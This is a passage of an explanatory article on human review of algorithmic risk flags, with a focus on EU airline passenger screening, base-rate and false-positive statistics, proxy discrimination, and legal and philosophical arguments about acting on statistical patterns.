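# Human Review of Algorithmically Discovered Risk Patterns

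## From a pattern in data to a decision about a person

In human review of algorithmically discovered risk patterns, people check what a computer has found in old records before an organisation acts on anyone because of it. An algorithm (roughly, a computer program) searches records such as flight bookings, benefit claims, customs declarations or loan histories for combinations of features that are more common among known offenders or defaulters than among everyone else. The organisation can then look for the same combinations in people it has no prior reason to suspect.

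The two recurring questions are whether an organisation may ever single people out because they fit a pattern a machine discovered and, if so, what a human check must include to be more than a formality.

The questions come up in several fields. Border and police authorities screen airline bookings for signs of terrorism and trafficking. Customs services look for smugglers, and Indonesian customs analysts have a machine-learning tool that searches for similarities to patterns from previous cases (WCO News, *Dossier*). In predictive policing, police forces use predictions to direct their attention. Welfare offices can use algorithms to judge who qualifies for unemployment benefit or housing assistance. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, noted that banks can use them to decide who gets credit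 and at what interest. The European Union also plans to screen visa-free visitors through ETIAS, a travel authorisation that is not yet in operation. *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reported an indefinite postponement in August, and in October *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026) still gave no launch date.

### One passenger, five steps

A hypothetical passenger buys her ticket two days before departure, pays in cash, and flies a route that drug traffickers also use. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) on airline data gives these three features as an example of what national authorities screen for. Her booking creates a passenger name record (PNR), which holds the unverified information she gave the airline or travel agent, including dates, itinerary, contact details, means of payment, and baggage. Under a 2016 EU directive, the airline sends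 the record to a Passenger Information Unit, a dedicated office in each member state, a day or two before the flight leaves.

The chain starts with a pattern, found long before she books. Suppose the unit has records of old bookings and knows that some belonged to traffickers. An algorithm compares those bookings with the rest and finds that 20 in every 100 traffickers' bookings combined this route, a late purchase and cash, against 2 in every 100 of the others (the numbers are invented). That difference is a pattern, meaning a statistical regularity in past records. The claim that future travellers who fit the combination are more likely to carry drugs is a risk hypothesis, which nobody has tested yet. It could fail because traffickers change routes. It could also fail because the data include only the traffickers who were caught, and so may over-represent groups the police were already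 watching, as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out for police records generally.

An algorithm can also find a pattern without a theory of why the features go together. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), legal scholar Janneke Gerards gives a hypothetical example in which late booking, searching online for information about planes, frequent visits to the airport toilet and messages in a certain language might together correlate with terrorism. Few investigators would have thought of that combination, which makes the method attractive but is also a good reason to have a person review its results.

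The pattern becomes an indicator when the organisation adopts it for screening. Somebody has to decide this, even if only by leaving a default setting unchanged. In the passenger system, the directive's chapter on the *Responsibilities of the Member States* permits each unit to analyse bookings in order to create new criteria or update old ones. The unit must set and regularly review those criteria together with the police and other authorities that will receive the results. EU law calls these "pre-determined criteria", and the Commission also calls them targeting rules. At this point the unit has adopted a rule about late cash purchases on one route. It has not yet assessed the passenger, and the rule would be the same if she had not travelled.

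She enters at the third step. The unit's software compares her booking with the indicator, finds all three features and issues a flag, which legal texts also call a "hit" or a "positive match". People can easily read too much into a flag, partly because the same software also checks passengers against watch lists. A watch-list match usually goes wrong because two people share a name, and a date of birth will often resolve the confusion. The Commission describes this kind of error when it explains why staff must verify matches. An indicator flag can be wrong even when every detail behind it is correct. The passenger did pay in cash, did book late and is on that plane, but she is flying to a funeral, and checking her identity will not reveal the mistake. The precision of such flags (the share of flagged people who really pose the risk) depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all screened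 people who pose it.

So the fourth step is for someone to look at her case. The directive requires the unit to review every positive match individually, by non-automated means, and only then to pass data on, case by case. A reviewer can consider information that the indicator left out. In one case that the Commission recounts, a flag suggested that a traveller might be heading for a terrorist training camp, and the travel history then showed many earlier trips to the same place, with attempts to conceal the destination. For the woman on her way to the funeral, the history might show nothing of interest, and the reviewer should then drop the flag. According to the Commission's figures for 2019, which include watch-list matches, automated processing picked out 0.59% of passengers, and the units forwarded data on 0.11% of all passengers to the authorities.

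The fifth and last step is the consequence. Police or customs officers may question her, search her bags or let her walk past. The Commission counts even an extra check on arrival among the adverse effects that nobody should suffer without human intervention. In other settings the consequence can be more serious, such as when a welfare office stops a payment or a bank refuses a loan.

### Where indicators come from

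A customs officer who has spent ten years arresting couriers may know that they buy late and pay cash, and can write this down as a rule. Programs built on such rules go back to the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, in which specialists supplied the knowledge and programmers encoded it. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that strict logical rules fit a messy world badly, and that getting the knowledge out of the experts takes a lot of time and money. A great advantage of these rules is that the expert can give a reason for each one and a colleague can dispute it. The rules may still be unfair or inaccurate. Gerards, in the Verfassungsblog article, warns that people think in stereotypes too, and that the patterns they believe they see can be very stigmatising.

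Developers of a trained model don't write the rule themselves, but give the algorithm past cases whose outcomes they know. In Gerards's simplified account, a programmer gives positive feedback when the algorithm picks out someone a court convicted, and negative feedback when it picks out someone harmless. The programmer repeats this until the predictions are good enough to validate. The result may be a score instead of a yes-or-no rule, in which cash adds some points, the route adds more, and a return ticket subtracts a few. If the developers then freeze the model, its criteria and their weights stay as they were on the day of the test. Gerards compares the frozen model to a snapshot, and its weakness is that it doesn't reflect later changes in the world. But freezing has a large advantage for supervision, because the model that flags the passenger is the same one the reviewers tested.

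A self-learning system lacks that advantage. It changes its own criteria, or their weights, while it is in use, and no person approves the change. For example, three drug seizures on a Tuesday might raise the weight of cash payment by Wednesday. A passenger who would have gone through on Monday is then flagged on Thursday by a version of the system that nobody has examined. People build such systems because they stay up to date, but Gerards notes how easily people stop understanding how they work. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the CJEU, the European Union's highest court, ruled out such systems for screening passengers against pre-determined criteria.

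In practice, an algorithm may discover a pattern that a person then writes down as an ordinary rule, so the indicator looks like an expert's work although no expert thought of it. The Commission describes something similar when it says that analysis of booking data may show that traffickers favour a certain route, and that units can build a new targeting rule on the finding. Being easy to read doesn't make such a rule worth adopting, because the pattern behind a rule that flags late bookings paid in cash on a certain route may still be a coincidence.

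The law on ETIAS sets out in some detail how statistics become risk indicators. Under the chapter on *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, the inputs include statistics that show abnormal rates of overstaying or refusal of entry for a specific group of travellers, and correlations between answers on the application form and overstaying. From these and from evidence that member states supply, the Commission defines the risks in general terms. It then specifies them, and must review the specific risks at least every six months. A central unit turns them into indicators that combine data such as age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and occupation. The unit must assess each indicator before use, evaluate it afterwards, and revise or delete it where necessary, after consulting a screening board.

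Even this much human handling does not remove every difficulty. The same chapter forbids indicators based on information that reveals ethnic origin, but it allows them to include city of residence. A city can serve as a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that stands in for a protected one. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula make this point about home addresses in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023).

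### Two places for a human check

Human judgment can enter the chain at two points. Indicator review comes between the pattern and the indicator, and checks whether an organisation may adopt a pattern as an indicator, keep it, or withdraw it. Case review comes between the flag and the consequence, and checks the case of one flagged person before anyone acts on the flag.

Experts need to vet the rule and an officer needs to check each flag, because the two reviewers see different things. Whoever reviews the indicator can see how the rule behaves over thousands of bookings, for instance that it mostly catches people from one immigrant community who buy from travel agents that take cash, but cannot see that this traveller was going to a funeral. The officer who reviews the case can find out about the funeral, but sees only one file at a time, or a few dozen in a week, which makes it hard to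 distinguish a rule that is nearly always wrong from one that has produced a few false alarms by chance. If the officer clears her, the rule stays in place and can flag the next person travelling to a funeral.

European authorities have rejected both economies, at least for air passengers. The CJEU held that a unit must define its criteria so as to keep the number of wrongly identified innocent people to a minimum, and must still review each match individually. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) closes off the opposite shortcut. In the Board's view, the facts and evidence on which a unit targets travellers must already be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion before the screening starts. During case review the unit must check once more that the suspected offence has an objective link to air travel, and the Board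 calls this "an additional necessary safeguard". So the later check comes on top of the earlier one and cannot rescue an indicator that had no proper basis. (The Board advises on data protection law across the EU; its statement interprets the judgment and does not have a judgment's force.)

Each of the two reviews also depends on the other's results. Many dropped flags are the best evidence that an indicator misfires, but this evidence has to reach the people who can change the indicator. They also need to know what happens after a unit forwards a case. The Commission found that in some member states, police and other authorities told the units little about what became of the passengers whose data they had received. The authorities cited confidentiality, data protection and the length of investigations. In one state they thought that national law gave them no basis for reporting back on individual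 cases. A unit that gets so little feedback may use the cash-and-route rule for years without learning whether it has ever helped catch anyone.

### Meaningful and nominal review

Indicator review and case review together make up human due diligence, a duty to investigate before relying on a machine's finding and to document the investigation. Without a record, an outsider such as a court or a data protection officer cannot tell whether anyone investigated.

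Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, information, time and skill to reach a different result, and does so when the flag is wrong. In nominal review, which exists only on paper, the reviewer approves flags whether they are right or wrong. The passenger could meet either kind. One officer has her travel history on the screen, twenty minutes to spend on it, and a supervisor who will accept "no grounds" as an answer. Another officer, who signs the same form, has a queue of four hundred flags, sees only the words "matches trafficking profile", and would have to justify in writing every decision not to forward a flag. Indicator review can also be nominal, if the committee that approves new rules has never turned one down and never looked at a test result.

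Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on earlier work, gives several reasons why people "rubber stamp" what a computer has prepared. They may lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case, and following the computer's advice reduces their responsibility if things go badly. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, adds to the problem. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officials in the passenger units can engage meaningfully with the output while they face thousands of false matches. They also complain that the Court left unclear what form human intervention must take.

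The passenger statistics are not enough to tell whether that doubt is right. In 2019 the units forwarded fewer than one in five of the passengers the software had flagged, so the reviewers clearly did not approve every flag. But the totals include watch-list mix-ups, which are easy to dismiss, and they don't show whether the reviewers dismissed the right people. Testing that would require tracking flags already known to be right or wrong through the review process and checking whether the reviewers treated them differently.

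## Why a discovered pattern is weak evidence about one person

The officer who opens the file of the woman flying to the funeral has to decide how much weight to give the flag. Usually it should get little, mostly for statistical reasons. The pattern may be an accident of the data. The offence may be so rare that nearly everyone who fits the pattern is innocent. The old records may mainly show whom the police used to check, and a neutral-looking feature may stand in for ethnicity or religion. Rarity is the hardest of these problems to overcome, because it weakens the evidence even when the pattern is real.

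### How an algorithm finds a pattern

The simplest method is rule mining. The algorithm goes through combinations of features, counts how often each one turns up among known offenders and among everyone else, and keeps the combinations that pass certain thresholds. Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, write such a rule as X ⇒ c. Here X is a set of features, such as a certain route, a late purchase and cash, and c is a label, such as "trafficker". Three numbers describe the rule:

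- support = the number of records that contain X and carry the label c
- confidence = support / the number of records that contain X
- lift = P(X and c) / (P(X) × P(c)), where P is a share of all records

If an archive contains 10,000 bookings, 100 of which belonged to traffickers, the invented rates from before mean that the combination occurs in 20 traffickers' bookings (20 of every 100) and 198 other bookings (2 of every 100). The support is 20 and the confidence is 20/218, or 9.2%. The lift is also about 9.2, so a booking with these features is about nine times as likely as an average one to be a trafficker's.

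Lift is useful because confidence can mislead. In this archive 99% of bookings are harmless, so the rule "paid by card ⇒ harmless" would have a confidence of about 99% even if payment method had nothing to do with trafficking. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, mention an extreme case from a standard test dataset. A search by minimum support and minimum confidence returned a list that began with more than 197 million rules whose two sides occurred together less often than chance would predict.

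A classifier is a trained model that gives each person a score, and the organisation flags everyone whose score is above a threshold it picks. A lower threshold catches more of the real cases but also flags more innocent people. The classifier learns from the same kind of archive as the rule miner and can fit coincidences in it just as easily. These coincidences are harder to spot in a classifier because there may be no short list of combinations to read.

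### Patterns that arise by chance

Suppose an analyst tries 1,000 combinations and none of them has any real link to trafficking. Under the usual test, a combination passes if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one no more than 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that about 50 of the 1,000 will pass. Hämäläinen and Webb do the same calculation for 100,000 spurious patterns and get 5,000. Searches easily reach thousands of combinations, since 30 yes-or-no features allow 4,060 combinations of three.

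Liu and colleagues also showed the effect by experiment. They generated 100 random datasets, each with 2,000 records and 40 attributes, so any rule an algorithm found was false. When they searched for rules covering as few as 200 records without correcting for the number of tests, every dataset yielded at least one "significant" rule.

One remedy is to test the 50 survivors again on records that weren't used in the search. Each worthless pattern again has a 5% chance of passing, so two or three of them will pass twice. They will look very well supported to a manager who doesn't know about the other 997. The analyst can do better by dividing the 5% by the number of patterns being tested (the Bonferroni correction). With 50 survivors, each must then pass at 0.1%, and the chance that even one worthless pattern passes falls to about one in twenty.

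Strict tests also remove real patterns. In another experiment, the same researchers planted one real rule in each dataset. It covered 400 of the 2,000 records and predicted the right label 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the Bonferroni correction, they detected the rule in only 44 of 100 datasets, and they did worse when they split the data into a search half and a test half. They detected it almost every time with a slower method, which shuffles the labels many times to estimate what chance produces in that particular dataset. The result therefore depends heavily on how the analyst tested the pattern, and those who approve an indicator need to know how many others the analyst tried.

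A pattern can also combine a real association with an irrelevant feature. Hämäläinen and Webb give the example of being male, having prostate cancer and having a name that contains the letter G. The first two are related and the letter is irrelevant, but all three still occur together more often than they would if being male were unrelated to the other two. Most measures would therefore rate the pattern as interesting. A passenger rule might pick up an irrelevant feature in the same way. If cash and the route matter but an aisle seat doesn't, a rule that includes all three will still do well on the archive, and some travellers will come under suspicion partly because they had an aisle seat.

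Passing the test only means that a link probably exists. With enough records, even a trivial difference passes. Liu and colleagues therefore let experts in the field decide what level of confidence is high enough to be of interest, whatever the sample size.

### Rare offences and the precision of a flag

Suppose the pattern is genuine and the organisation has adopted it as an indicator. The precision of its flags depends on three quantities: the base rate p, the share s of real cases it flags, and the share f of innocent people it flags.

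precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of all travellers who are real cases and are flagged. The denominator adds the share who are innocent but are also flagged.

Suppose that 100 of 10 million travellers pose the risk, and that an indicator flags 90% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are invented and generous to the indicator. It would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900. Its precision, the share of flagged people who pose the risk, would be 90/10,090, or 0.9%.

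The flag raises the chance that a given traveller poses the risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, so someone who has time to look at a few thousand files should start with the flagged ones. But any one flagged traveller is still about 110 times more likely to be innocent than guilty. People easily miss this because "the indicator catches 90% of traffickers" sounds like "90% of the people it catches are traffickers".

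Even if the indicator caught all 100 real cases, precision would rise only to 1%. Cutting the wrong flags to a tenth would raise it to about 8%. For half its flags to be right, the indicator could flag only about nine innocent people in every million. The base rate makes the most difference, and the developer can't change it. The table shows the same indicator (s = 90%, f = 0.1%) applied to 10 million people.

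| Real cases among 10 million | Right flags | Wrong flags (about) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

The base rate also explains why results from an archive can be so misleading. The rule about late cash purchases on one route had a confidence of 9.2% in the archive, where one booking in 100 was a trafficker's. At an airport where the figure is one in 100,000, the same rule would flag 20 of the 100 real cases and about 200,000 innocent travellers, so only one flag in 10,000 would be right. The pattern is no weaker there, with a lift still about ten, but traffickers are so rare that a flagged traveller is still very unlikely to be one. Developers who train on an archive rich in offenders will therefore see a much higher confidence figure than officers at the airport will. A reviewer can improve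 on the flag only by bringing in facts that the indicator didn't use.

### Terrorists and card fraud

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies became interested in mining databases for signs of terrorist planning. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that this would not work. Part of their argument is that terrorists are very rare. They cite law professor Jeffrey Rosen's calculation that a 99% accurate search for the 19 hijackers among nearly 300 million Americans would have identified some 3 million people as potential terrorists.

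They also argued that such accuracy is unattainable anyway. Major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years, and each differed from the last in planning and execution, so an algorithm has too few similar cases to learn a dependable pattern. They did not think investigators could look for unusual behaviour instead, since everyone is unusual in some respect and terrorists could take care to act normally.

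Jonas and Harper give the example of a search by Hank Asher, the owner of an information service called Seisint. In the days after the September 11 attacks, Asher searched its data for people with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists. An early search returned 32,000 people. His final list had the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper count the rest as false positives, which gives an error rate above 99%, even though Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated.

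Five hijackers among 1,200 names is more than 60,000 times the share of hijackers in the whole population, but hindsight probably accounts for much of that. More than 99 in 100 of the people listed took no part in the attack, so the list is a poor basis for acting against them. The paper favored starting from known suspects and tracing their connections. US authorities had already linked two of the hijackers to al-Qaeda, and members of the group shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card. Taipale (2007) disagreed in testimony to the US Senate a month after the paper appeared, arguing that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that good design could reconcile them with privacy.

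A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, agreed in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that the automated identification of terrorists was neither feasible nor desirable. But it saw some use in searching for patterns that analysts already had reason to connect with a plot. Even a search that finds only repeats of earlier plots can force terrorists to try new and unproven methods. The committee thought pattern-based mining was mainly useful for deciding where to send scarce investigators. It said officials should not arrest people, search them or withhold their rights because of a data-mining result alone. It also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programs then in use.

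Banks and card companies successfully use similar methods every day, which is the best reply to this pessimism. Neither Jonas and Harper nor the National Research Council denies this. Jonas and Harper note that fraud models draw on many thousands of known examples a year. The Council adds that commercial users usually have plentiful, well-organised data and can find out what really happened, so they can use the system's errors to improve it. A card company can ask a customer whether she made a payment, and if the flag was wrong, she has only had a short conversation. Marketers tolerate much lower precision. According to Jonas and Harper, over 90% of the people marketers target as likely new customers don't buy, and each miss wastes perhaps a dollar and a moment of somebody's time.

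The argument against data mining for terrorists therefore applies where cases are few, differ from one another and seldom have a recorded outcome, not to all patterns. Card fraud would normally sit further down the table than terrorism. Drug smuggling presumably falls in between, since couriers are much more common than terrorists and searching a suitcase often shows within minutes whether it contains drugs. However, these searches provide outcomes only for the people whose suitcases are opened.

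### Records of the people someone chose to check

The archive omits uncaught offenders, which skews it mainly because the authorities don't catch people at random. Officers search some groups and routes much more than others, so a pattern that an algorithm finds may reflect their search habits rather than differences in crime.

Suppose that 100,000 people a year fly on each of two routes, and that 100 on each route carry drugs. Customs officers have always distrusted the first route, so they search 10,000 of its passengers, picked at random, and only 1,000 on the second. On average they will find ten couriers on the first route and one on the second. An algorithm that compares known couriers with all other passengers will find ten times as many couriers on the first route as on the second. Testing this pattern on next year's records would confirm it, because the officers will have the same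 search habits.

If the customs service adopts the route as an indicator and moves all 11,000 searches there, it will find about 11 couriers on that route and none of the 100 on the other. The new records will seem to confirm the indicator, and they will go into the next round of training. This is a feedback loop, in which the indicator helps to produce the evidence that later supports it.

The service can break the loop by comparing finds per search. In this example, the officers found one courier per 1,000 searches on both routes, so the comparison would show that the routes were equally risky. To make it, the service must record the searches that found nothing and keep searching some people on the second route. Even finds per search may mislead if the officers select passengers by hunch rather than at random, because their hunches may be better on one route than on the other. It is also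 possible that the first route really is worse and deserves the attention. No one can distinguish between these explanations using an archive that contains only the successes.

Selective records also limit what anyone can know about an indicator's performance. When the offence is rare, the share f of innocent people who get flagged is fairly easy to estimate, because it is nearly the same as the share of all travellers who get flagged. Estimating s, the share of real cases that get flagged, requires knowing how many real cases there were. A claim that an indicator "catches 90% of traffickers" therefore usually means that it flags 90% of the traffickers in the archive, who may have been the easiest to catch.

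In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, doubts that any police database meets the legal requirement that authorities enter people on objective and non-discriminatory grounds, because it considers discriminatory policing to be built into such databases. The charge is broad, and the article offers no measurements to support it. But a developer who trains a model on police records still needs some answer to it, and can't answer it by showing that the model is accurate on those same records.

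### How a neutral feature becomes a proxy

If records over-represent an ethnic group, deleting the ethnicity column will not correct them. Other columns contain some of the same information, and an algorithm that looks for anything associated with known offenders will tend to find those columns.

For example, suppose a minority makes up 10% of travellers and smuggles at the same rate as everyone else. Officers search members of the minority more often, so the minority makes up 40% of known smugglers. Half of the minority buy tickets from small travel agents who take cash, compared with 5% of other travellers. Within each group, customers of these agents are no more likely to smuggle than anybody else. The agents' customers make up 9.5% of all travellers (half of 10% plus 5% of 90%), but they make up 23% of known smugglers (half of 40% plus 5% of 60%). The algorithm therefore finds a lift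 of 2.4 for buying from such an agent, although the agents have nothing to do with smuggling and the data contain no column for ethnicity. If the organisation adopts the pattern as an indicator, more than half of the people it flags will belong to a minority that makes up only 10% of travellers.

In this example the pattern comes entirely from selective searching. If officers had searched both groups equally, the lift would be 1 and there would be no pattern. In practice a feature may be a proxy and also have a real link to the offence. For example, a route may be popular with traffickers and also be the one people from a certain country take to visit their families. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), an article on passenger screening, gives flying to or from a specific country as an example of a criterion that looks neutral but can lead authorities to select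 people of one background disproportionately. The article adds that predictive criteria now often come from data mining, so this effect can arise without anyone intending it.

Booking data offer many opportunities for this. Airlines' records have a free-text field for general remarks, and EDRi points out that it may contain meal requests, which can indirectly reveal a passenger's religion. Under the 2022 judgment on passenger data, authorities may no longer collect such remarks, apart from certain details about unaccompanied children. The route, the travel agent and the means of payment are much harder to do without, because this is the information that makes bookings useful for finding traffickers.

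### What the European passenger figures measure

The best-known error rate for passenger screening comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in Case C-817/19. According to paragraph 106, individual review in 2018 and 2019 found that the matches were incorrect for "at least five out of six individuals identified". The Court took this from the European Commission's 2020 working document, whose figures for 2019 work out at about 81% dismissed, slightly less than five in six.

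The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the false positives limited the system's suitability for fighting terrorism and serious crime but did not make it unsuitable, since it had identified some passengers who posed a risk. The Court held that the system's suitability depends essentially on the human check that follows. EDRi replied that if a "margin of error" can exceed 80%, there is no real limit on how bad the automated part may be, as long as someone reviews the matches afterwards. EDRi has a point, because the Court set no minimum precision.

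But the figure doesn't measure the precision of patterns, because it mixes pattern flags with matches from watch lists and other databases. A wrong date of birth can show almost for certain that a watch-list match is a mistake, whereas a reviewer who dismisses a pattern flag has only judged that the traveller looks harmless, which doesn't verify that the flag was an error. Some of those travellers may have been smuggling, and nobody will know if they weren't searched.

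When the unit passes on a flag, it means only that the reviewer saw grounds for a closer look. The police may then find nothing, or may never report back, so the flag isn't a verified success. Nevertheless, according to eucrim's summary, the Commission's review concluded that the system was working as intended because only a small fraction of passengers' data went to law enforcement. That shows restraint but not accuracy, since random selection could have produced just as small a fraction.

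*Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports 111,588 technical matches nationwide for 2019, of which 1,960, or less than 2%, remained after review. Many of the false matches were errors of identification that had little to do with prediction. They were caused by similar spellings of names, and the bookings often lacked a date of birth.

Newer figures list database matches and pattern matches separately, at least at the start of the process. The Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), the German government's answer to questions in parliament, covers about 177 million passengers, with frequent flyers counted more than once. Database matches produced 242,427 cases for review, and pattern matches produced 4,615. The Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) gives 207,409 database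 cases and 6,831 pattern cases for the year before. In October 2025 the German unit had 83 patterns in use, 53 of them for the federal police, 27 for customs and three for the federal criminal police.

These German patterns flag far fewer people than the indicator in the worked example. They picked out about 26 passengers per million in 2025, whereas a rate of 0.1% would be 1,000 per million. So they don't necessarily overwhelm reviewers with wrong flags. Their precision could be above 1% if the patterns are good and the offences common enough, but it could also be close to zero.

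The published outcomes don't show how often a pattern correctly picks out an individual. Reviewers forwarded 100,406 cases in 2025, about 41% of the total, but the Bundesregierung doesn't say how many of them came from patterns. It reports no results for the 76,204 referrals that arose from alerts about objects rather than people. For alerts the police already had about people, it lists 12,819 measures in which officers met the passenger and confirmed the identity, including 1,556 arrests. For the 4,615 cases that began with a pattern, it gives no separate count of travellers stopped, searched or found to have done anything wrong.

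## Arguments for and against acting on a statistical pattern

If the German government published the outcomes of those 4,615 cases and they showed that one traveller in three was smuggling, some people would still object to stopping anyone because of a pattern, while others would ask why the police don't use patterns more. They could agree on every figure and still disagree about what an authority must know about a person before it acts.

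Most of the arguments support one of three positions. The strictest is that an authority should never act on a person because of a pattern. The middle position is that an authority may use a pattern to decide whom to look at, but needs independent evidence about the person before doing anything else. The most permissive is that an authority may act on a pattern once tests show that it predicts well enough.

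### Never

The case for "never" runs like this:

1. An authority may act against a person only because of something she has done or is doing.
2. A match with a pattern shows only that she resembles other people who did something.
3. So an authority may not act against her because of the match.

The second premise is a fair description of the way many tools work. *Precision justice* explains that risk scores for criminal defendants compare data about one person with the combined records of people "like" them.

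Philosophers mostly discuss the problem using a courtroom example. A thousand people attend a stadium event, but only ten bought tickets. John was there, and the court knows nothing else about him, so the probability that he got in without paying is 99%. Most people think the court should not find against John, although they would accept a videotape that was no more reliable. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) try to explain this reluctance in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. Psychologists have found it too and call it the Wells effect, as the philosopher Lewis Ross notes.

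The 99% figure in John's case is more than a hundred times the precision of the passenger indicator in the earlier worked example. If it is wrong to find against him even at 99%, a more accurate indicator will not resolve the objection.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, traced the reluctance to act on statistics alone to a missing causal connection. In her main example, a cab forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night, and six out of ten cabs in town belong to a company called Red Cab. It is therefore 60% probable that Red Cab is responsible, and a civil court normally requires only more than 50%. But Red Cab's share of the cabs neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. Testimony from a witness who thought the cab looked red would supply a causal connection, even if he were rather unreliable, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red to him.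 Thomson calls this individualized evidence. Without it, a jury that correctly finds against Red Cab has only been lucky. She has considerable sympathy with the view that imposing liability without such evidence is unjust.

Thomson's account supports the second premise less than it first seems to. She allows that statistics can be individualized evidence. If a firm's workforce differs sharply from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant. By the same reasoning, if the woman on her way to the funeral were a courier, that might explain why she paid cash. Her payment then counts as individualized evidence against her, though very weak, since a funeral explains it equally well. So Thomson's distinction rules out only matches on features that have no causal link to the offence, such as the aisle seat.

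Other scholars doubt that the distinction should matter so much. Schmalbeck replied to Thomson in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, finding her main argument unconvincing but admitting to being far from sure that it was wrong. Krauss (2022) argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistical evidence is enough even for a conviction. Courts don't consistently reject it either. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) notes that courts treat purely statistical evidence as sufficient in lawsuits over harmful substances.

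Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by sensitivity: a belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Someone who believes her lottery ticket has lost only because the odds were a million to one would believe this even if she had won. Someone who checked the numbers in a newspaper probably would not, although newspapers sometimes misprint them. The finding against John is not sensitive, because if he had been one of the ten who paid, the proportion of gatecrashers would have been the same and the court would still have found against him.

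Enoch and colleagues developed this account, but they deny that it gives courts a reason to exclude statistics. They would rather their children live under a legal system that uses less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people than under one that convicts only on sensitive evidence. They consider the opposite choice a kind of fetishism. They think incentives are a better reason to be suspicious of statistical evidence. If John knows that the court will go by the proportion of gatecrashers, he has no incentive to buy a ticket, because he will lose the case whether or not he buys one.

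The incentive argument applies quite well to screening. A courier who gives up the trade will probably also stop buying late cash tickets on that route, and so will stop being flagged. But a traveller flagged for age, nationality and city can't get rid of the flag by behaving well. This is a good reason to prefer indicators based on conduct.

The view that one should never act on a statistical pattern is much less convincing when the pattern is only used to decide where to look. Enoch and colleagues observe that some decisions about allocating resources or taking precautions raise no suspicion, even when they rest on statistics. A customs service has to station its officers somewhere, and if one route really has more smuggling, sending more officers there doesn't declare anyone on that route guilty.

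### Only as a lead

The middle position accepts both points:

1. Authorities can't examine everyone, and a genuine pattern lets them find more real cases with the same effort.
2. Harming a person requires evidence that would probably have been different if she were innocent.
3. A pattern seldom supplies such evidence, but an investigation can.
4. So a pattern may start an investigation, and only what the investigation finds may justify going further.

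The National Research Council took roughly this view of data mining for terrorists.

How much new evidence strengthens the case for acting on a flag depends largely on whether it is independent of the original indicator. The earlier indicator produced 90 right flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. If a reviewer then finds that a flagged traveller gave a false address, and false addresses are 100 times as common among flagged traffickers as among flagged innocent travellers, the odds of trafficking rise from 90:10,000 to 9,000:10,000, and the probability from 0.9% to about 47%. If the reviewer instead finds that she bought her ticket from a small agency that takes cash, and nearly everyone who pays cash uses such agencies, her file will look worse but the probability will stay at about 0.9%, because the flag already reflected the cash payment.

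A more basic objection is that investigation is itself a harm. An officer may question the traveller in front of other passengers and go through her bags, and she may miss her connection. Even if the officer only reads her travel history, a stranger has looked into her private life without her knowledge. Nearly all the people investigated because of an indicator like the earlier one are innocent.

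The harm also falls on some people more than others. A woman who flies the same route four times a year to see her parents, and always pays cash, will match the pattern every time. Harcourt, a law professor, argues in the short essay *Minority Report* (2011) that concentrated police attention damages a profiled group's job prospects, education and family life, and that this damage leads to more crime.

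Defenders of acting on statistical leads can reply that every passenger walks through a metal detector and few feel wronged. But everyone shares that burden, and it casts no suspicion on any particular passenger. The comparison therefore supports light checks, especially when the authority applies them widely. A pattern that justifies glancing at a booking may not justify opening a suitcase, even if officers call both "following a lead".

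### Yes, if validated

The permissive position starts from the fact that people generalise too:

1. Anyone who makes decisions about strangers has to generalise.
2. A generalisation that has passed a fair test is usually better than one that nobody has tested.
3. So if a pattern predicts better than the people who would otherwise decide, the authority should use it.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended the first premise in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that judging people as individuals does not differ sharply from judging them by a group, since even an eyewitness is credible only because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right. He also argued that a generalisation can be useful without being true of every member of a group. But he did not conclude that authorities may use every statistically sound generalisation, and he gave separate reasons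 for caution about race, including people's tendency to give it too much weight.

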